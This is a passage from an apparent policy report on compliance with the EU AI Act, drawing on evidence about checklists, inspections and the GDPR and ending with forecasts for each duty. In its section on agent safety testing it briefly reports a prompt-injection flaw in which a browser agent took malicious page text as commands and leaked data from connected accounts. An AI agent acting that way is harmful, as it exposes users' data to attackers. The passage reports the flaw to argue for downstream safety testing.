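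Nemecek and colleagues warn that without institutions able to verify such claims, watermarking could become "an empty compliance ritual". The worry applies more to text than to images, because outsiders can read many image watermarks. They argue that nobody could tell if a company were faking its watermark, though they have not shown that any company is. That difficulty of detection makes the duty almost as hard to enforce as New York's audit rule. A company could easily provide much of the missing evidence by publishing pairs of answers written with and without the watermark, and stating what share of its text it leaves unmarked.

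Some products may not suit marking. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes fact-checking software whose drafts editors rewrite several times, until nobody can separate the machine's words from the editor's. It also discusses artificial data made for training other models, which may learn the watermark as if it were part of the subject. The paper concludes that firms must design marking into a product from the start. It offers an argument rather than measurements, and it predates the Commission's final guidance. Its interpretation of Article 50(2) as requiring a label that people can understand also goes further than the article's wording. But its basic point seems right for downstream firms, since marking is much harder for a company that helps people edit their own writing than for one that sells pictures.

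### Inside one company

Tests of finished products can't explain why a firm did what it did. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed an AI startup with about ten people in development and related jobs. The startup makes software that trains and supports industrial workers. None of its products is high-risk, but its managers decided to prepare for the high-risk rules. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so he saw things that outsiders seldom see but also had a stake in the work going well.

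In November 2025, eight of the staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements drawn from the Act. The researchers then tracked three of the resulting tasks for eight weeks:

| Duty | Time spent | What the company did | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice (Article 50(1)) | About 2 hours | Checked the existing notices and wrote down the result | None |
| Logging (Article 12) | About 32 hours | Installed software that records each step the AI takes | Engineers can trace the cause of an error |
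| Technical documentation (Article 11) | About 8 hours | Interviewed developers and drew diagrams of the system | None |

The chatbot already had an AI icon, a name that resembled a well-known AI product, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. The company concluded that it met Article 50(1) and filed a note saying so.

The company was already complying in substance before the law arrived. The rule is meant to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and this chatbot gave them three clues. The firm only had to produce a document, but calling this symbolic compliance would penalise every firm that behaved well before the law. The two hours of work helped a future inspector but did nothing for users, so this case should not be counted among the Act's achievements, even though the firm did nothing wrong. The check also recorded only that the clues were there,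 and nobody asked users whether they had noticed them.

Logging is the best example of a duty that changed a product. It let engineers look up what went wrong instead of relying on customers' descriptions, which were often incomplete. They had already wanted such a tool, so the law mostly gave them a reason to install it sooner. When the work ran into trouble on the first day, the chief technology officer still allowed only one more day because of a customer deadline. The finished system records which customer organisation used the AI but not which person, so it can't show who checked a result, which the Act requires for certain high-risk systems.

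The developers saw no such benefit in the diagrams and called their value apart from compliance "negligible". They rated formal risk management similarly low and put it in the "Money Pit" part of their chart, meant for high-effort, low-impact work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's explanation is that staff took a duty seriously when it helped users or themselves, but treated it as box-ticking when it seemed to help only auditors. The Commission is also partly to blame, because it had still not published the simplified documentation form it owed to small companies twenty months after the Act's adoption.

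This was a favourable case because the company had volunteered, already held ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 27001 certificates, and employed someone to think about the Act. After the workshop, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and money. A startup without a governance officer would probably do the logging, because engineers want it, and put off the risk file as long as possible.

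### Human oversight

The startup also had human oversight before anyone asked for it. Users review what the AI produces, and the software takes no action by itself. The first compliance task was to document this with screenshots and diagrams. Screenshots can prove that a review screen exists, but an inspector also needs to know what people do there.

People who work with a usually reliable system tend to accept its suggestions, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

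These doctors were better trained for their task than most recruiters are for theirs. The exact figures won't carry over to hiring, because the experiment contained far more errors than a good product would make and the doctors weren't treating real patients. The gap between the two groups does support the Act's requirement that overseers be competent, but meeting that requirement guarantees little, since even the best group missed more than half of the errors.

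An employer can use a CV, a certificate and a job description to prove that the person overseeing its hiring software has the competence, training and authority to do so, but these documents don't describe how that person reviews the software's rankings. A recruiter who opens only the top 50 applications may notice a weak candidate among them but will never find a strong one the software ranked 300th. Checking a small random sample from the bottom of the list would help more than another training course.

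Some products give a human overseer little chance to intervene. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents, including five browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf. Two of those five gave users no way to step in once a task had begun. Four of the 30 could act alone but had no documented way to stop them. HubSpot's agents ask for approval by default, but a business can set them to start automatically and work in the background without it. An employer could appoint a well-qualified overseer for such an agent and still have no human making any of the decisions.

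### Training and impact assessments

The AI literacy duty has applied longer than any of the others in this section. A count of firms that offer training would tell us little, though it would be easy to produce. Compliance officers who answered the survey would be assessing their own programmes, and those who said they train their staff could mean anything from a ten-minute video to a week of practice.

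The startup's workshop is a useful example because the researchers recorded what participants took from it. It would look good as evidence of AI literacy training. One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil", and another had learned how much the law had in common with the team's own aims. But one also complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that the 90-minute workshop did not make developers experts and that the change in attitude may not last. They measured opinions and recorded what the team did next, but did not test whether anyone had become better at spotting a fault in the product.

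A sensible audit would include a test of staff a month after the course. Auditors could ask a recruiter what the screening tool is not suitable for, and whom to tell if its rankings look wrong. If a firm's recruiters can't answer, the firm has paid only for proof that they attended, even if it complies with Article 4.

Fundamental rights impact assessments are still voluntary, so a count of those completed so far would measure voluntary interest rather than compliance. Many of the deployers that will have to do them may not know this, and only three of the twelve free compliance checkers that Tao and colleagues studied mention the requirement.

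The startup's experience suggests how the assessments could go wrong. They resemble the formal risk management that its developers saw as work for auditors, and a city council will receive the form when it is about to start using a product it has already chosen. Counting completed forms will then be much less useful than counting those that led a council to change how it used the tool or to give it up. Researchers could start now by checking how many of the data protection impact assessments that public bodies already write describe a risk that the vendor's brochure doesn't mention.

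### Safety testing of AI agents

Most agent developers in the index are downstream providers. Developers other than the leading AI companies and the Chinese developers rely mainly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and add the tools and permissions that let the model act.

Firms that build AI agents publish very little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a report on how the developer tested that agent for risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had written all four, and no firm that built its agent on another company's model had published one.

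Business certificates were far more common, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. HubSpot is typical of companies that sell to businesses. Its agents run on OpenAI's models, and it has security certificates. It says an outside company has tested the system by trying to break into it, but it doesn't publish the method or results. Customers can therefore learn that HubSpot looks after their data, but they can't learn how often its agents do something they shouldn't.

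A firm may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private. The researchers used public information, gave the companies four weeks to correct it, and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The AI Act also doesn't require the developer of an ordinary, low-risk agent to publish safety tests, so these firms weren't breaking a rule. The figures therefore show what companies disclose voluntarily. Developers published task performance scores for nine of the 30 agents, so they do publish test results when these help to sell the product.

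When a downstream firm builds an agent, some of the danger comes from what the firm adds, so it is risky to assume that the model's developer has already done the safety work. Perplexity's Comet is a browser whose agent can read web pages and act on them without asking for approval. In 2025, security researchers found that the agent could treat text on a malicious page as a command, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. A test of the model alone could easily have missed these flaws, because they depend on the model having a browser and access to the user's accounts.

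## When compliance has reduced harm

Pessimists about AI rules expect firms to produce things like security certificates, training records and reject buttons, and change little else. These are easy to count, but counting them can't show whether the pessimists are right. Alder and Birch look the same by that count, although only Alder fixed its product.

Testing the pessimistic view requires measuring the harm itself before and after a rule takes effect, preferably with a comparison to places where the rule didn't apply. Almost no such measurements exist for AI rules. Researchers have made them for surgery, workplace injuries and toxic chemicals, and have come fairly close for personal data.

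### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that all sponges are accounted for.

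*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers tracked 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 afterward. The death rate almost halved, and complications fell by more than a third.

Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals.

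| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |
| Who recorded complications | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Government health records |
| Evidence of use | Six key safety steps all done for 34% of patients before, 57% after | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations |

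The Ontario results don't quite prove that a compulsory checklist does nothing, though people often cite them as proof. A fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption. Chance could explain that difference, but the results are also compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death. They rule out anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

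The most obvious of several possible reasons for the gap is that Ontario's hospitals ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Each hospital reported its own compliance, typically through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, which covers an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, makes this point in its title. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, a study based on watching operations, found that teams there fell short too. Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among those patients, but this is limited evidence that completing the checklist saved lives, because teams are most likely to skip steps when a patient is already close to death.

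The eight hospitals also had more help than those in Ontario. Each had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and the researchers told each hospital where its care was weak before it started using the checklist. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training.

Ontario may also have had less room to improve, since about 61% of its operations were day cases, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation* reports a fall in deaths at a Chilean hospital and suggests that the checklist helps most where care has not yet reached a high standard. In the original study, deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. But complications there clearly fell, so good care beforehand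 can't be the whole explanation.

Finally, the original result may have been inflated. The study had no comparison group, and people tend to work better when they know researchers are studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the result, but every team still knew about the project.

At two of the eight hospitals, patients did better even though the completion rate, the share of patients for whom teams did all six steps, didn't change. At one, in a low- or middle-income country, the rate was zero both before and after the checklist was introduced, but the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. An inspector looking only at the completion rate would have recorded total failure. At the other, in a rich country, the rate was 94% both before and after, and complications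 fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Either the conversations between staff helped in ways that the six steps didn't capture, or something other than the checklist contributed.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. A 2016 review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Some Canadian doctors criticised the Ontario study's methods in an article published by Longwoods, but they had helped to introduce the checklist and so had a stake in the answer. The best evidence that the checklist works comes from Scotland. The 2024 review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths there fell by 36.6% in relative terms after a national programme introduced the checklist, while patients who didn't have surgery saw no similar improvement. Neither the eight-hospital study nor the Ontario one made such a comparison.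 However, the checklist was part of a wider safety programme, which may explain some of the fall in deaths.

A compulsory checklist can probably save lives, then, but a reported completion rate of 98% is almost no evidence that it has.

### Workplace inspections

It is hard to tell whether safety inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

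California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by choosing some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The margins of error are wide, and the true fall in injuries could be as small as 2%. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed firms' sales, jobs or chances of survival.

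The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims because employers' safety logs would have misled them. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order firms to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. For example, in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled after OSHA, the federal safety agency, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

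Levine described the Californian study as a randomised trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The inspected firms were chosen at random. However, the researchers had no list of the firms in the draw that were not chosen, so they had to build the comparison group themselves.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did hold a proper lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%, which is similar to the Californian result. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, gives smaller figures from the analysis that the researchers had committed to in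 advance. Across 13,251 workplaces, injuries fell by 3% among those that the lottery picked and by 4% among those that inspectors actually visited. That result narrowly failed the usual test for ruling out chance.

Part of the difference probably arises because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected, which made the two groups more alike. Adjusting for this is reasonable but requires assumptions. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on because it avoids those assumptions and comes from an analysis fixed beforehand, which researchers can't tune to the results. Inspections still look like good value on that estimate. Each cost about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, so OSHA spent around $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

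Other studies also suggest that inspections reduce injuries, but they differ on how much and for how long. Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate at which OSHA targeted them for inspection, since these were otherwise much alike. Inspections reduced injuries in the following year but not afterwards, whereas Levine had found signs of a benefit lasting at least five years. The effect was clearer in manufacturing than in health services. Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a review of 23 studies up to January 2013, concluded that inspections probably reduce injuries by 3% to 23% in the long term, but rated the evidence low or very low quality. Some workers in those studies doubted that inspections work, because employers can fix a hazard just for the day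 of the visit.

Penalties seem to matter. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covered 43 studies of enforcement and related policies, and found strong evidence for some of these policies. The head of the institute behind the review, quoted in the trade magazine EHS Today (2016), said that inspections ending in a penalty work much better than the possibility of an inspection. Cochrane had judged the effect of fines uncertain, but its search for studies ended three years earlier.

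OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can inspect fewer than 1% of them, according to *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing workplaces better. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well as a more elaborate method.

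### Rules that require a plan

For many risks, inspectors have no written standard to check against, as they do for a guard rail. Some laws instead require each firm to study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the case for this approach, called management-based regulation, in a 2003 article. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, give the example of Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme. It requires managers to assess what could go wrong, write an emergency plan, train staff and tell the neighbours, but it doesn't specify safety equipment or set a limit on accidents.

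The AI Act's risk management duty for high-risk systems works in much the same way, as does its fundamental rights impact assessment. Both seem likely to produce little more than paperwork, so it is important that a similar rule has worked.

In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and write plans for reducing the risk. The states didn't specify what the factories had to change or how much they had to cut. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 factories across the country. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more than the others, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste.

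This is encouraging, but the release figures came from the factories themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. A factory that had just written a plan to pollute less might have been tempted to report that it had done so. The changes in production make the result more believable, although factories reported those too. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

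Another, more innocent explanation for the success of planning is that some managers who had to look for waste probably found savings, since a factory that spills or vents less solvent has to buy less of it. An employer that looks for bias in its hiring software is more likely to find a legal problem than a saving.

### What the GDPR did to data

Researchers who measured tracking and data storage directly have found that the GDPR achieved more than cookie banners alone suggest. The banners suggest it achieved little, because most websites with a reject button kept tracking visitors who pressed it.

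Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted trackers, pieces of software that collect data about visitors, on 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. The average EU site had 16.6 before the GDPR and 22.8 afterwards. Tracking therefore increased, but sites outside the EU added more, going from 9.3 to 19.4. If EU sites had added the same number, the comparison would be:

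expected: 16.6 + (19.4 − 9.3) = 26.7  
actual: 22.8  
difference: about 4 trackers, or 15%

The estimate depends on what EU sites would have done without the law. If their trackers had grown by the same percentage as those on other sites, they would have had about 35, and the GDPR's effect would be more than twice as large. But sites that start with few trackers may have more room to add them, in which case the true effect is smaller than 15%. The researchers checked the period before the law and concluded that the two groups' tracker counts had probably been moving in parallel. A different way of deciding which sites the GDPR covered gave a reduction of only 1.7 trackers.

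About half the reduction was in the trackers that most threaten privacy, those that collect and share personal data. The effect on advertising trackers, which are the most lucrative, was small.

Earlier studies disagree about whether the GDPR changed tracking. *Clash of the Trackers* (2019) describes one that found no significant overall change across 1,200 popular EU sites. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites another in which 27,000 leading sites cut their use of outside technology vendors in Europe by 15%. Miller and colleagues note that several studies found an early fall followed by a rebound. A rebound in the raw numbers is compatible with their own result, because tracking was growing everywhere and the GDPR seems to have slowed that growth.

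A larger effect appears in firms' data storage and computing, which website visitors never see. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a global cloud-computing company. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than comparable American firms, relative to the period before the law. The pattern held in manufacturing as well as software, and it remained when the researchers left out firms that used web services, so cookie banners can't explain it. Results were similar among start-ups and among firms that used only one cloud company, which makes it less likely that EU firms had just moved their data elsewhere.

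The amount of data a firm stores is only a rough measure of privacy, because the records don't show whether firms deleted medical histories or old product photographs. The study also excludes multinational companies, which hold some of the most sensitive data. Still, firms that delete customer files or never collect them leave less data for thieves to steal.

Firms store less data but keep tracking people who refuse cookies, probably because storage and tracking affect profits differently. Under the GDPR, a firm that keeps personal data has to protect it, answer requests to correct or delete it, and face penalties if it leaks. Demirer and colleagues estimate that this raised the cost of data by 22% but total production costs by less than 1%, so most firms could afford to hold less. A website that honours a refusal, by contrast, loses advertising income straight away.

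### What separates success from failure

All the successes involve something researchers could count, such as deaths, injury claims or trackers. This doesn't prove that a countable outcome helps, because researchers can only report a success they can measure, and Ontario's deaths were countable too. Two cases in which people acted on the measurements are better evidence that it helps. In Gujarat, factories cut water pollution after auditors began sending honest readings to a regulator that used them. The eight hospitals learned about their own weak spots before they adopted the checklist.

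Hiring software can meet this condition through tests with paired CVs. A general office assistant with many uses will find it much harder, because nobody has agreed what to count. The AI Act's reports of serious incidents won't solve this on their own. Like the entries in the injury logs, they will probably increase when an authority starts checking them, and a firm with many reports may just be more honest than its competitors.

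Inspection has the broadest support, with several studies from two levels of American government, although the effect is usually modest. It should carry over to AI only in part. A factory inspector can see an unguarded saw, but a ranked list of candidates looks much the same whether or not the ranking is biased, so inspectors of hiring tools will have to bring their own tests. However, a fault found at a screening company can be fixed for the applicants of every employer that uses its product, whereas a factory inspection mainly protects the people who work there.

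The evidence that staff have to take part comes almost entirely from hospitals. Several studies found large benefits where a hospital combined a checklist with team training or a wider safety system, but Urbach and colleagues knew of none that was a randomised trial. In an operating room, the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurse hear the same question, and any of them can object to the answer. A recruiter who reviews rankings usually works alone, and the engineers who could fix a fault work for another company. An employer could imitate the surgical pause by having two recruiters and someone from the vendor review twenty rejected applications together each month.

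Bennear provides the main evidence that a plan can reduce harm when it fits the hazard, and the hospital that started giving antibiotics on time is a small example. Planning rules suit general-purpose AI in principle, because no authority can list in advance everything that firms will do with a language model. In practice, a firm can satisfy a planning rule with a plan for the wrong hazard, as Birch did with its name-swapping test, which leads to means-ends decoupling. Plans bought as templates are especially likely to address the wrong hazard.

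Money may matter as much as any of these conditions, though none of the studies was designed to test this. Employers in California pay for injuries through their insurance. Injuries cost the firms in Levine's study about $25,000 a year on average, so a 26% fall saved each firm or its insurer around $6,600 a year. An employer whose software wrongly rejects returning mothers loses some good candidates, but it never learns who they were and pays nothing unless one of them sues. The hiring rules will therefore need more outside pressure than workplace safety rules to have the same effect.

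Authorities could find out how much pressure is enough by copying the lottery. When the high-risk rules start in December 2027, a national authority could choose some of its inspections at random from a list of screening companies and keep the list, which the researchers in California didn't have. A year later, it could run the same paired CVs through the products of inspected and uninspected companies. This would cost little more than the inspections.

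## A forecast for each duty

Random inspections could show within a year whether the hiring rules had improved any products. Until an authority tries them, anyone who wants to know how firms will respond has to reason from older rules and from the few AI duties that already apply. The pessimistic view is easiest to test when it is broken into separate claims:

1. The duties are ambiguous.
2. Firms judge for themselves whether a duty covers them.
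3. Paper costs less than change.
4. Inspectors mostly see paper.
5. So most firms will produce paper.

The evidence for these claims comes largely from hiring audits, cookie banners and workplace law. Any conclusion about AI firms in 2028 is an inference from it, even if that evidence is solid.

### How well the premises hold

The duty of human oversight is ambiguous because the employer has to decide how much competence is "necessary". Technical standards were supposed to fill such gaps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their first standard for the Act, published in October 2026, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The rest are still in development. A screening company may therefore have an official way to show that it is well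 run before it has one to show that its rankings are accurate.

Other duties are clear enough. An employer can easily understand a duty to keep logs for six months, and the law firm Cobalt notes that the Commission has published guidelines on the transparency rules. New standards may not do much to clarify the ambiguous duties. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the standards must cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that works in a hospital may be nearly meaningless in a school.

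New York's hiring law is the main evidence that firms use their freedom to decide whether a rule covers them. The AI Act gives them somewhat less freedom. A provider may claim that its hiring tool falls under an exception to the high-risk list, but it must first write down its assessment, which authorities can ask to see. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop this registration duty, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept it in a simplified form. A provider that claims an exception therefore leaves a record, unlike a New York employer that decides the law doesn't cover it and says nothing. But a firm that says its general office assistant was never a hiring tool has nothing to register.

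Paperwork usually costs a firm less than changing what it does, though not always. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, separate the administrative costs of a rule, such as producing documents, from its substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product. Substantive costs can be tiny. Website owners could untick a cookie box in a minute, and the screening company could remove employment dates from CVs in an afternoon. Changes become expensive when they delay a release or reduce revenue.

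The 2026 amendment made it easier for firms to test for ethnic bias. These tests need data about ethnicity, which privacy law mostly forbids firms to process. Until this year, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process it for this purpose. Employers and other firms may now do so too when it is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. The new article permits these tests but doesn't require them, so it will help Alder and probably make no difference to Birch.

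Inspectors will probably see mostly paperwork for the next few years. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. They went to model providers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities, many of which started late, will supervise most downstream firms. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance would be, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai.

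Inspectors could test products instead, as researchers did with cookie banners, but the results would be noisy. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a regulator without access to a system's internals sees only a sample of its behaviour, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. This helps a firm that runs its own tests. If a biased tool has a 30% chance of passing a small test, a firm that tries five times and files only the best result has an 83% chance of a pass:

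1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

An authority can prevent this by choosing the CVs itself and running the test once.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if firms did whatever is cheapest, an assumption pessimists tend to leave out. Many firms don't do that. At the startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed, the engineers installed logging because they wanted it, and some managers would be ashamed to sell a tool that penalises mothers. The argument is strongest for duties that nobody inside the firm cares about.

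### A firm with three options

A simple model shows how much depends on inspection. All its numbers are invented. A firm can ignore a rule, comply on paper for €30,000 or comply in substance for €200,000. The fine is €3 million. A serious fault in the product would cost the firm €1 million, and complying in substance cuts the chance of one from 5% to 2%. An inspection always exposes a firm that has ignored the rule and exposes a paper complier 20% of the time. If the authority inspects 2% of firms, the expected costs are:

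ignore: 0.02 × €3,000,000 + 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €110,000  
paper: €30,000 + 0.02 × 0.20 × €3,000,000 + 0.05 × €1,000,000 = €92,000  
substance: €200,000 + 0.02 × €1,000,000 = €220,000

Paper wins. Other inspection regimes give different results:

| Chance of inspection | Chance that inspectors see through paper | Ignore | Paper | Substance | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20% | €65,000 | €83,000 | €220,000 | Ignore |
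| 2% | 20% | €110,000 | €92,000 | €220,000 | Paper |
| 2% | 80% | €110,000 | €128,000 | €220,000 | Ignore |
| 20% | 20% | €650,000 | €200,000 | €220,000 | Paper |
| 20% | 80% | €650,000 | €560,000 | €220,000 | Substance |

Real compliance is the cheapest option for firms only when inspections are both frequent and thorough. If an authority inspects ten times as many firms but still reads only their files, firms produce more paperwork. If it learns to recognize when files don't reflect practice but rarely visits, the paperwork is no longer worth the expense, and firms go back to ignoring the rule.

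The general condition is that substance beats paper when

extra cost of substance < expected harm avoided + expected fine for paper

At 2% inspection and 20% exposure, the right-hand side is €30,000 + €12,000 = €42,000. The extra cost is €170,000.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) analyses a similar game using Indian penalties. A firm can either spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance or risk a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Complying costs less once the chance of both a breach and a sanction exceeds 2.9%, so the book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. That seems right, but the game gives firms only two options. In the invented example, a firm that could only ignore the rule or comply in substance would comply in substance once the chance of inspection passed 5.7%. If the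 firm can also comply on paper, that threshold rises to 23%.

The maximum fine depends on a firm's size. A firm with a turnover of €100 million can count as a "small mid-cap", the amended Act's term for companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. For most breaches, its maximum fine is now 3% of turnover, or €3 million, down from €15 million.

For the screening company with a turnover of €4 million, the maximum fine is €120,000. Even if inspectors came every year and always detected paper compliance, that approach would cost the company €200,000 in this model, less than the €220,000 for substantive compliance. A small company's real compliance costs might be lower, but fines alone may never be enough to make it change its product. An order to take the product off the market would be a much stronger deterrent.

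The model also includes only the harm the firm pays for. If a fault did only €1 million of damage in total, complying in substance would be a waste, since it costs €200,000 and prevents an expected loss of €30,000. It becomes worthwhile for society once a fault does more than about €6.7 million of damage in total, most of it to people such as rejected applicants, but the firm still prefers to comply on paper.

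Real managers don't know these probabilities and may overreact to a single fine reported in the news, as some French websites seem to have done. The model is a guide to what pushes firms toward or away from compliance, and its totals mean nothing on their own.

### The forecasts

These forecasts describe how firms that know a duty applies to them will usually respond. They cover the period to the end of 2027 for notices, marking and training, and to the end of 2028 for the other duties. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely that forecast is to be right.

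| Duty | Expected response | Confidence | Main reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notices | A real notice, often easy to overlook | 85% | It is cheap, visible and rarely costs sales | A test of 1,000 chatbots finds no notice on a third of those that need one |
| Marking of synthetic content | Marks on most images from large developers, patchy marking by small apps, text marks that outsiders can't check | 75% | Small apps gain nothing from marking and few people test them | A repeat of the 2025 test finds marks on over 80% of apps that use outside models |
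| Technical documentation | Complete files and few product changes | 80% | Inspectors can check a file more easily than a product | Most files in a random sample record a failed test and the repair that followed |
| Human oversight | A named, trained overseer who misses most errors | 75% | Careful review costs hours on every vacancy | Overseers at ordinary employers catch most deliberately misranked applications |
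| Monitoring and incident reports | Useful logs, but few reports of discrimination | 65% | Engineers want logs, while a report invites a lawsuit | Employers often report bias that they found themselves, before anyone complains |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Forms completed after the decision to buy | 80% | The form comes late and nobody has to act on it | At least one assessment in five changes or stops a planned use |
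| AI literacy training | Short courses with little lasting effect | 85% | The law sets no level that staff must reach | A month later, trained staff spot faulty output clearly more often than untrained staff |

Notices and logs are exceptions to the simple conclusion that firms will only produce paperwork. A firm fulfills the notice duty just by displaying a notice, and engineers want logs anyway.

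Incident reporting is the hardest duty to predict. An employer that reports discrimination gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so most will probably decide that an odd pattern in the rankings was not serious enough to report. But a single well-publicised fine for hiding an incident could change that quickly, which is why confidence in this forecast is only 65%.

The forecast for documentation could also prove too pessimistic if downstream firms start to press their suppliers for better documentation. 高 reports that the Commission has opened a complaints channel for downstream providers who think a model provider's technical documentation is inadequate. The screening company might hesitate to report a supplier it can't replace, but an industry association could complain for its members. A few upheld complaints would improve the information available to everyone who builds on that model.

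The table leaves out firms that do nothing to comply. In the model, ignoring the rules is cheapest when the chance of inspection is below 1.25%, and America's workplace safety agency can inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces it covers. Many small employers will probably ignore the Article 26 duties in 2028, mostly because they have never heard of them (confidence 70%). An authority could test this forecast by asking a random sample of small employers that use ranking software to name who oversees it and show the logs. The forecast would be wrong if most could do both.

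### Customers, courts and suppliers

Customers leave products that don't work, so firms have good reason to fix the faults customers can see, whatever inspectors do. An employer will cancel its subscription if the screening assistant crashes or ranks an absurd candidate first, but it never meets the good candidate ranked 300th. Firms therefore have less commercial reason to fulfil the many duties in the Act that protect people other than the customer, such as job applicants.

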